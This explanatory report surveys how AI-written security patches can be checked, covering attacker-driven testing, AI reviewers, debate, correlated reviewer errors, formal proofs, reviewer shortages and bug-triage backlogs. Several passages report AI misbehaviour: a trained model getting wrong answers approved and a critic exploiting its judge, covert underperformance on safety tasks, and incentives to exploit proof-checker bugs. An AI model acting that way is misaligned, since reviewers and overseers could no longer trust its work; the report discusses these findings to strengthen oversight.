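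*P2Patch* uses an AI attacker instead of random variations, and every new exploit the attacker finds becomes a permanent test for later patches. The search runs for up to four rounds, and the attacker's success rate did not fall overall. It found a new exploit in 41% of runs in the first round, and in 37%, 53% and 50% of the runs that reached the second, third and fourth rounds, although only eight runs reached the fourth.

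To measure the benefit, the researchers wrote separate attacks and withheld them from the system. Average coverage of attacks that the official fix blocks rose from 78.1% with a single patching attempt to 84.7% with the full procedure. Coverage of attacks that still worked after the official fix rose from 42.1% to 62.5%. The cost per vulnerability rose from $0.45 to $2.09, which is still trivial compared with the cost of an hour of an expert's time.

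One of those incomplete official fixes was in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could write files outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's path started with the folder's path. But if the folder is `/tmp/x/target`, a file in the neighbouring folder `/tmp/x/target_EVIL` also passes, because its path starts with the same characters. The developers fixed this more than nine years later by including the slash at the end of the folder's name in the comparison. The 2016 check would look sensible to most reviewers, but one test with a folder named like `target_EVIL` would have exposed the flaw.

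The *P2Patch* experiment also provides rare evidence of what human reviewers add after strong automated checks. Two reviewers examined each patch that had passed, without knowing which model wrote it. They looked for unintended changes, weakened security logic and interference with the tests. They rejected one of 99 patches when Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the system and 26 of 92 when GPT-5.6-luna ran it. The paper does not establish how many of those rejections were right, but the automated checks had not indicated that reviewers would reject one model's patches so much more often.

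*P2Patch* describes its result as "bounded hardening, not proof". The attacker searches only for exploits of the reported vulnerability and has a limited budget, so finding none doesn't prove that the patch is secure. The maintainer still has to decide whether the search covered the program's important entry points and whether the patch keeps the features that users need.

### Comparing the program before and after

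Running the old and new programs on the same inputs can reveal changed behaviour, the most common fault in Team Atlanta's sample. AutoPatchBench compared each patch with the developers' fix, but a newly found vulnerability has no such fix. *DeepDiff* (2026) instead checks whether a patch preserves the program's previous behaviour. Any difference on inputs unrelated to the vulnerability suggests that the patch has broken something.

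This works well for ordinary names in the display-name example. A ten-byte name should produce the same result before and after the patch, and a machine can test thousands of such names. The 200-byte name should produce a different result, because the patch is meant to reject it.

The hard case is a name of exactly 16 bytes. The original program accepts it, and so does the patch that doesn't account for the export tool, so a comparison finds no difference. A correct patch rejects it, and the comparison reports a change in behaviour. Someone who trusted the comparison would prefer the wrong patch. The method treats the old program's behaviour as correct except where the bug report justifies a change, and only a person who knows about the export tool can see that the old behaviour is wrong here.

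A related check is to compare security scanners' alerts before and after a patch, as Rabbi and colleagues did. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) did this for more than 20,000 ordinary GitHub issues. They used three scanners, kept files that at least two had flagged, and confirmed the findings by hand. Llama 3.3's patches introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities, while the developers' patches for the same issues introduced 12. On a smaller set of issues, the newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced three and the developers introduced two.

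Scanners can therefore catch some of the flaws that a patch adds. Requiring two scanners to agree reduces false alarms but means missing flaws that only one can detect.

### Review by a second model

All the checks so far run code or match known patterns. A second model can also read a patch and explain what might be wrong with it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. It caught substantially more deliberately inserted bugs than paid reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who started from its comments caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

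By late 2025 OpenAI had put a successor into everyday use, and it was reviewing more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run code. A reviewer who saw only the changed lines of the `sign_up` patch could not have found `change_name`.

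The developers of this reviewer let it miss some bugs so that its warnings would usually be right, because they expected programmers to ignore a tool that raises many false alarms. This is sensible for an advisory tool, but it makes a lack of comments weak evidence that a security patch is correct. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee. When they gave the reviewer less time to reason, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

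Other AI reviewers make the opposite mistake and reject correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged that correct programs failed their requirements. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which 12 current models reviewed matching correct and buggy hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected 2% to 59% of the correct ones.

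If 200 of 1,000 patches were wrong, a reviewer that missed 3.5% of wrong patches would approve seven of them. If it rejected 2% of the 800 correct patches, it would approve the other 784. If it rejected 59%, it would approve only 328, and a person would have to re-examine the other 472 or pay for new ones. The 3.5% miss rate may be optimistic for patches to large programs, because hardware designs small enough to simulate are easier to judge.

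Team Atlanta gave its AI reviewer the easier job of choosing between patches. It collected patches from several agents for the same vulnerability, kept those that passed the automated checks, and asked a model to pick the one most likely to be correct. When at least one candidate was wrong, the model's choices were correct more often than any single agent's patches for almost every number of candidates from three to ten. Three candidates gave the best result on average, and adding more did not reliably help. The researchers think the fault in a roundabout repair is easier to notice next to a clean one. But the model must always pick a patch, so a person still has to decide whether it is good enough to merge.

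Having a patch reviewed by a model from a different company than the one that wrote it may not catch more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by each of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than one from each, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company was no better than Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work.

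Evidence from outside patch review gives further reason for caution about AI reviewers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported that models doing research tasks preferred their own output to better human work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose one proposal from each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Wang (November 2026) repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

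A claim that an attacker can bypass a patch is easy to test, but no quick test can settle which of two research proposals is better. These results are therefore most relevant to the parts of patch review that can't be checked by running code, such as whether a changed feature still serves its users. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that a model can do worse work on some safety tasks without disclosing it, so projects should not assume that an AI reviewer has tried its best.

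### Debate before a less able judge

If a reviewer is less capable than the model that wrote the patch, a second capable model could argue against the patch and leave the decision to the reviewer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this approach, called debate, in 2018 as a way to supervise AI. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or weaker model decides which is right. The researchers hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending one.

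In an early experiment in 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. Later experiments found a benefit when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. A maintainer can see the whole patch, so it matters more whether debate helps when the judge can see everything.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed and defended a solution, the critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, judges made better decisions with the critic than with the defence alone. In those three, they accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many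 correct ones.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judges also checked less for themselves when a critic was present. In one of these pairings, the share of examined correct decisions in which the judge had worked through the problem independently fell from 67%–82% without a critic to 16%–31% with one. A tired maintainer might also rely on a critic instead of checking independently. Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique gave nearly all the benefit of several rounds of argument.

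This suggests a low-effort procedure for checking patches. After the tests pass, a strong model makes one attempt to find a fault and must supply an input that demonstrates it. For the `sign_up` patch, this critic would supply a test that changes a short name to a long one. The maintainer could run the test instead of deciding which model argued better. If the critic finds no fault, the maintainer still can't be sure there is none, just as after an unsuccessful search by *P2Patch*.

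People may be better suited than weak models to judge debates. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. By design, about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either answer, did not help.

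Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The AI judges had started far ahead of the human judges, so they had less room to improve. The human judges were laypeople reading short arguments about unfamiliar facts, and they were still wrong more than 40% of the time after the debate.

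Developers can also use debate in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its answers correct. The model soon learned to get wrong answers approved. When the researchers added a critic and trained it too, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's peak accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%.

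However, the critic also exploited the judge in early trials by writing longer and longer objections, and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting objections to 150 words, which sometimes left the critic too little room to explain its objections. In patch review, accepting only objections backed by a working demonstration might prevent the same abuse, at least for faults that someone can demonstrate.

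### When two checkers make the same mistakes

Adding another reviewer helps only when it catches something that the first one missed. Suppose each of two checkers misses a wrong patch with probability m, and r is the correlation between their misses. Then the probability that both miss it is

m² + r·m(1 − m)

If r is 0, their misses are unrelated. If r is 1, they miss exactly the same patches and the second checker is useless. For checkers with different miss rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general form:

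p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 30% | Both miss, if each misses 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 16.6% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 10% |

Correlation between checkers' errors does proportionally more harm when the checkers are good. If two checkers each miss 30% of wrong patches and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same wrong patch about twice as often as they would if their errors were independent. If each misses only 10%, this happens more than five times as often.

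Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of 15 openly available models that judged whether simple claims were true. It averaged 0.25 for the models' written answers and was 0.28 for simple classifiers trained to read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

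The formula explains why diversity helped so little. Its first term depends only on how often each checker is wrong, so a different checker's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of diversity. A project choosing a second AI reviewer should therefore consider each candidate's catch rate on similar patches before considering who made it. Song's experiment supports the same conclusion.

Larger panels have the same problem. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts k judges with average correlation r into an equivalent number of independent judges:

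k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

By this measure, nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the task's answers were inherently ambiguous, so the figures may not carry over to code.

Team Atlanta's results allow a rough check with real patches. Of the 630 results, 145 (23%) were wrong patches. If these had been spread at random, only about five of the 63 vulnerabilities would have had none, but 29 had none. For one vulnerability, many agents wrote patches that relied on the same attacker-controlled number. These are errors in writing patches, but a model that makes a mistake when writing may well overlook it when reviewing.

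*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated. If that continues, better models will miss fewer wrong patches, but a second model will catch a smaller share of the ones the first misses.

A person can be useful without being the best reviewer. If one AI reviewer misses 10% of wrong patches, adding a second that also misses 10% leaves 5.5% undetected when the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Instead adding a person who misses half of all wrong patches, independently of the AI, leaves 5%.

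Such independence is hard to achieve because some patches are difficult for everyone, and a maintainer who reads the AI's summary first will tend to look where the AI looked. Maintainers could reduce the overlap by reading the patch before the AI's review and by focusing on information the model is unlikely to have, such as the old export tool's requirements.

### What a proof guarantees

How much a formal proof guarantees depends on its specification. For `set_name`, a useful one might have three rules:

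1. The function changes nothing outside the user's own record.
2. If a name has 15 bytes or fewer, the record then holds that name followed by a zero byte.
3. If a name has more than 15 bytes, the function returns an error and leaves the record unchanged.

If the specification had only the first rule, a proof checker would accept a function that rejects every name. The second rule excludes that function. The second and third rules also exclude the patch that accepts 16-byte names, so nobody would have to spot that mistake by reading the code. But someone had to remember the export tool to know that the limit was 15.

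*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much formal specifications could help with real code. The researchers wrote them for 500 ordinary programming issues and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on those issues. A quarter of the model's patches that passed the tests were wrong for at least one input. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share of issues it resolved from 85% to 95%. A carefully structured description in ordinary language did not remove the errors.

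The researchers could base their specifications on patches already known to be correct, which a maintainer facing a new vulnerability cannot do. When specifications in the study fell short, it was usually because they covered only part of the required behaviour, like the first rule for `set_name`. This happened regardless of outcome, with specifications falling short in 92% of the unresolved issues and 51% of the resolved ones. Ma and colleagues regard writing faithful specifications as an open problem.

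Even an impressive proof can leave out what an attacker needs. Slides from Lean (2026), the project behind the proof checker, describe an AI that translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved a theorem about it. In simplified form:

decompress(compress(d)) = d, if d is no larger than the output limit

This guarantees that people get their data back after compressing it, but it doesn't cover a malicious file that the compressor never produced, which an attacker would send to a decompressor.

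*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me in April 2026, reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker make the program unusable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs Lean programs. The proofs had assumed the runtime was correct. Fuzzing is still worthwhile after a proof because it tests the whole running program, including the parts the proof assumes are correct.

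The proof checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a short, bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Several groups have written independent checkers for Lean proofs, and running a second one should catch errors confined to the first. This is worth the small extra effort because an AI rewarded for producing accepted proofs would have an incentive to find such bugs.

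Proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce, though unevenly. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) cites tests in which models could verify over 58% of single functions but only 3.69% of programs made of several functions. Sophisticated fixes usually involve several functions. AI agents have since completed far larger proofs. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher took 11 days to write a complete, computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines. However, that theorem already had a precise statement, and most software has no equally precise statement of what it should do.

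Easier proofs would therefore shift expert work from reading patches to deciding what the program must do. This could save a lot of expert time on code that changes often, because one specification can serve for many patches. If an expert spends ten hours on the rules for a component and AI then proves that 50 patches follow them, the specification takes 12 minutes of expert time per patch. For a component that needs one fix in five years, reading the patch would take less time.

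Some fixes also have to change the specification. The old specification may have permitted the vulnerability, as a 16-byte limit would in `set_name`. A patch that follows that specification can have a valid proof and still leave the flaw in place. If an AI proposes a new specification together with new code, the proof shows only that the two agree. The maintainer still has to judge the specification against what users and other parts of the program need.

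## Whether the pool of qualified reviewers is shrinking

Even when an AI supplies a proof that its fix meets the specification, someone who knows the program has to decide whether the specification is right. Catalini and colleagues predict that such people will become scarcer as AI takes over the routine work that juniors learn from. Whether the pool of qualified reviewers is already shrinking depends partly on what "shrinking" means.

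Suppose a project has four maintainers who can judge a typical security fix, and ten fixes arrive each month. The pool can shrink in three ways:

- Fewer qualified people: one of the four retires, leaving three.
- Fewer people for each fix: all four stay, but 40 fixes now arrive each month, so each maintainer has ten to review instead of two or three.
- Fewer people above a rising standard: all four stay and only ten fixes arrive, but the fixes have become so complex that just one maintainer can follow them.

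Recruiting one more maintainer of the same ability would replace the one who retired. It would help little with a fourfold rise in fixes, and not at all with fixes that the new maintainer couldn't understand either.

### How few people can judge a fix

Many projects have very few maintainers. Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects* (2026) describes an informal count by a Reddit user, who checked the authorship of every change to 23 core projects, including the compression tool xz and the command shell bash. Eleven of the projects relied on one or two people.

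Larger counts gave similar results. Actu Alt Plus' *4 mainteneurs ou moins signent 80 % des commits* (2026) reports on Census III, a study of the most widely used open-source software. In 64% of the projects, four or fewer developers had written 80% of the changes. Open Source Security (2025) found that about half of the 13,000 most downloaded packages on npm, the main registry of JavaScript code, had a single maintainer.

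Counts like these may overstate the number of people, because one developer can appear under several names or email addresses. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) merged such duplicates across 189.9 million projects. The number of projects that seemed to have at least two developers behind half of their changes fell from 18.7 million to 6.7 million. Most of the 189.9 million are probably small personal projects, so these totals are weak evidence about critical software, but the same double counting could affect any count of maintainers.

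The number of people who write a program's code is also only a rough guide to how many can review a security fix. It can leave out people who know the code well but rarely change it, and include prolific authors who know little about security. Each of these counts covers a single period, so none can show whether the number of reviewers is rising or falling.

*TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) cites a study of what happens when key people leave a project. Of the 1,932 popular GitHub projects studied, 16% had been through a period of abandonment. New core developers revived 128 of these, but the other 187 did not recover. The study predates AI coding agents, so it provides a baseline for turnover but does not measure AI's effect on it.

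Projects also can't replace a trusted reviewer quickly, because trust takes time to earn and attackers know its value. In 2024, a developer discovered a backdoor in xz, planted by someone who had spent more than two years making useful contributions and had become a co-maintainer alongside the project's overworked founder. A small project that urgently needs a second reviewer therefore has good reason to appoint one slowly.

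Most maintainers do this work without pay. Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* bases this finding on a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers. According to Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*, 60% of the respondents had quit or considered quitting, and only 3% had received income from an open-source foundation. Sonar reports that in another round of the survey, 22% had quit a project and 36% had considered it.

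These figures are alarming, but they are not evidence of a recent decline. The share who had quit or considered quitting was almost the same from one survey to the next, and someone who leaves one project may later maintain another. Surveys of current maintainers also miss people who have left open source altogether.

The pressure may have grown since then. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Among those running projects with more than 50 contributors, burnout had become the main worry about AI-assisted work, ahead of code quality. More respondents said that new contributors needed extra mentoring than said they needed less. The maintainers who mentor them also review patches, so training future reviewers leaves less time for review in the meantime.

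### Whether new experts are arriving

Fewer students are choosing computing. National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that enrolment in computer and information science fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4% at four-year US institutions, 12.3% at two-year institutions and 10.4% at graduate level. Total enrolment barely changed. The figures are preliminary, but the National Student Clearinghouse also reported a decline in computing enrolment the year before, including a 14.0% fall at graduate level.

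AI is probably only part of the reason enrolment fell. Michigan Public (2026) attributes the 2025 fall in graduate enrolment across all subjects largely to federal policies that limited student visas, and says students were also turning away from computing because of AI. Both declines followed years of expansion.

Whatever the cause, lower enrolment can't have reduced the number of qualified reviewers yet. A student who started a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in about 2030 and may need several more years to earn a critical project's trust. The effect on review would come in the 2030s, and AI may have changed the job completely by then.

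Hiring affects the supply of reviewers sooner. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used US payroll records to show that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini found that junior employment fell at US companies that adopted generative AI compared with other companies, mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors. Senior employment kept rising.

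Neither paper can fully separate AI from other causes, such as higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology. If the pattern is real, though, the supply of experienced developers could keep growing for some years while the supply of people who might replace them falls. Catalini and colleagues' prediction could therefore be right even if a count of today's experts showed no decline.

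The security profession seems to have stopped growing rather than started to shrink. ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* cites an estimate by ISC2, a professional association, that the world had 5.5 million cybersecurity workers in 2024. That was 0.1% more than in 2023, after growth of 8.7% the year before. In ISC2's latest study (2025), 36% of the 16,029 professionals surveyed reported budget cuts and 24% reported layoffs, each one percentage point lower than the previous year.

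SecurityInfoWatch's *Cybersecurity Skills Gaps Now Outpace Headcount Shortages, ISC2 Workforce Study Finds* reports that ISC2's respondents now worry more about skills than staff numbers. SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), which draws on 947 respondents, describes employers as rebuilding their teams from the top, mostly by hiring senior staff. When one employer hires a senior specialist from another, the total number of qualified reviewers stays the same.

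None of these figures directly measures how many people can review patches. Most computing graduates never work on security, and many of the 5.5 million security workers monitor networks, manage risk or write policy. The number of people who could judge a change to the Linux kernel's memory management might be rising or falling by a large percentage without visibly changing the totals.

### Whether AI assistance weakens the skills that reviewers need

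If developers learn less when AI writes their code, the supply of reviewers could fall even if employers hired as many juniors as before. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers learn less this way. They recruited 52 people who used Python regularly, more than half of whom had at least seven years' coding experience. Participants had to learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, and had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. Half, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4o chat assistant, which could write the complete answer if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

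The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). If scores followed a bell curve, a typical person in the AI group did worse than about three-quarters of the group without AI. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, but everyone in it completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

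The largest gap was on debugging questions, which asked participants to recognise and diagnose errors. These were the questions closest to reviewing a patch. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI did better on them because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. The smallest gap was on questions about reading code.

Results also varied with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants into six groups:

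| Use of AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asked AI to debug or check code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

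People who kept asking the AI whether their code was right learned the least, even though they spent the most time. A junior reviewer who asks a model to check patches might also learn little. But the groups were very small, and participants chose their own methods, so those who asked good questions might have learned more with any tool.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to a reviewer's job. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. One group used an agent that edited the code directly and showed each edit for the student to accept or reject. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

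Students who used the agent produced more accurate programs and finished sooner, but they did much worse on questions about how their own code worked, scoring more than 0.8 standard deviations lower (p < 0.002). Students with stronger programming backgrounds understood their code better in both groups. Students who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand less.

Approving a series of edits evidently taught these students less than writing the code. But they had to answer most of the questions from memory, whereas a maintainer can look at the program while deciding. Nobody had told them to check the edits for security flaws, or that they would have to answer questions afterwards.

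How an AI tool helps may matter more than whether people use one. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) cites a school mathematics trial with nearly 1,000 students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved students' practice results by 48%, but those students scored 17% lower on a later exam without AI than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm.

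Some studies have found no damage from AI use. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites an experiment in which a code generator did not harm learning among 69 people aged 10 to 17. *ChatGPT* (Anderson, 2026) describes ten advanced students extending a large program, five of them with AI. Both groups used the same kinds of problem-solving, but the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference in how often they used each kind.

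Working developers report both effects. In the survey in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents said AI had brought them significant learning benefits, and the same share named skill degradation as a challenge, so at least a quarter must have given both answers. They may be learning about more technologies while losing practice in the ones they knew. Developers come to understand a program by stepping through code with a debugger, reading documentation and talking through problems with colleagues, and respondents to *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said they did less of all three with AI.

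The two programming experiments with adults show that handing work to AI can reduce what people learn from the work. They do not show that a generation of developers will be unable to review code, because each measured the effect of a single session and reviewers develop their judgement over years. The experiments also used models that are old by 2026 standards. A newer agent can do a whole task without involving its user, which could reduce learning further, but it can also give better explanations to someone who asks for them.

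### What could enlarge the pool

One argument against a shrinking pool is that maintainers are getting new funding. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers triage and fix the new wave of vulnerabilities. The grants came from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega, one of the two organisations managing them, spent $5.8 million on 14 projects in all of 2025, according to Wondrasek's *Why the Open Source Maintainer Crisis Became a Boardroom Emergency* (2026).

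The grants are large for open source but small for the task. If an experienced security engineer costs $200,000 a year, $12.5 million would pay for about 62 of them for one year. By June 2026, Anthropic alone had reported vulnerabilities to 281 projects, so each engineer would have to cover four or five. Existing income is also very uneven across open-source foundations. The Linux Foundation brought in $292 million in 2024 and the volunteer-run Apache Software Foundation $2.4 million, according to *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

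Paying qualified reviewers to work more hours may still be the quickest remedy, because they don't need to be trained or vetted. Tidelift's survey found that paid maintainers spend more of their time on security. A volunteer who can give a project four hours a week might give it 40 if paid a salary, which would add as much review time as nine more volunteers.

AI developers also use outside security companies to verify findings before maintainers see them, according to the Atlantic Council, and the Microsoft and GitHub pilot used seven researchers in a similar way. These specialists can confirm that a bug is real, but they are less able to judge a fix that depends on a project's unwritten rules. Unless the companies train new staff, they are moving experts from other security work without increasing the total number of experts.

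AI could also let people with less expertise review fixes. In the Linux Foundation survey, three in four maintainers already used AI to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for logic errors. AI users estimated that it cut their review time by more than 40%, although about one in five developers said it slowed them down on the most complex tasks. Estimates like these can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still be just as bad at judging how much time AI saves them.

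Training could help people use AI well. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) concludes that working with AI is a skill people can learn, and that seniority does not reliably provide it. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), researchers gave students AI-written code with deliberate bugs. The students said the exercise made them practise reading, tracing and repairing plausible programs, which is much of what a patch reviewer does. The study relies on students' own reports, so it is still unclear whether such exercises help people catch more bugs.

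Finally, AI could plausibly give experts more time for review by taking over routine programming. But the developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* said they reviewed pull requests less often when working with AI. Employers may be using the time saved to produce more software, which would also add to the code that needs review.

### Which kind of shrinkage is happening

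Heavily scanned projects now have fewer reviewers for each fix. Curl's lead developer said in 2026 that security reports to the project had doubled in a year. If fixes also doubled and the team stayed the same size, curl would have half as many reviewers for each fix. The real ratio may be worse, because far more of the reports are now genuine and so lead to a fix.

If AI really did cut review time by 40%, curl would recover most of the capacity it lost, leaving it with about 83% of its earlier capacity for each fix. But a second doubling would require another saving of the same size. Christopher Robinson of the OpenSSF also told Axios that many people who report bugs now lack the knowledge to answer a maintainer's follow-up questions, whereas finders and maintainers have traditionally worked out a fix together.

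The pool of people who can judge the hardest fixes is probably shrinking. Models are attempting larger repairs, reviewers miss more when a flaw is unfamiliar, and employers already complain more about a lack of skills than a lack of staff. AI-assisted learning may also make it harder for newcomers to reach the required standard. But nobody seems to have tracked the difficulty of security fixes over time, and better explanations or simpler fixes could allow a typical maintainer to judge more of them.

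Nobody has the data to say whether the number of qualified reviewers is falling. Senior employment was still rising in the hiring studies, and the decline in students and junior jobs has had little time to affect it. Researchers could investigate directly by using code-hosting records to count the people who approved security fixes in each critical project every year, after merging duplicate identities. They could then test a sample of those people with patches known to be right or wrong.

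## What review costs when AI finds bugs by the thousand

Qualified reviewers' time costs far more than the computing that produces the findings they review. Stenberg's October slides quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells tools for securing applications. An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Triaging them at 30 minutes each would take security engineers 1,780 hours, which Contrast priced at $128,000. That is about nine cents of computing and $36 of labour per finding, not counting the cost of fixing any bugs.

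Anthropic and curl provide better evidence than Contrast's figure of half an hour per finding, which is a round number from a company with a product to sell. Anthropic publishes running totals for its bug-hunting programme, and curl's maintainers have described their workload in unusual detail.

### Project Glasswing from May to November 2026

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. About 50 partners use its model Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software, while Anthropic searches open-source projects. Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch what they find in their own products.

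Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude finds, before triage. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the bug, judges its severity, and writes a report for the maintainer if the bug is real. Anthropic also sends some findings straight to maintainers without this check.

The November totals below come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), and the May totals come from its first version. The August totals come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

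| | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Still without outside review | 21,119 | 21,145 | 31,590 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |

Over the summer, the outside firms reviewed about 32 candidates a day while Claude produced about 33 new ones, so the backlog stayed near 21,100. Between 26 August and 2 November, the firms reviewed another 1,368, or about 20 a day, while about 174 new candidates arrived each day, and the backlog grew by half.

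At 20 a day, the firms would need over four years to review the remaining 31,590 candidates, even if Claude found nothing more. At their summer rate, they would need a little under three years. Both estimates may be too long, since many candidates will turn out to be duplicates and about 3,200 have probably gone directly to maintainers. The firms review the most serious findings first. In May, Anthropic's model rated 27% of its candidates as high or critical severity. If the same share of today's backlog is that serious, the firms could review those findings in about 14 months at 20 a day.

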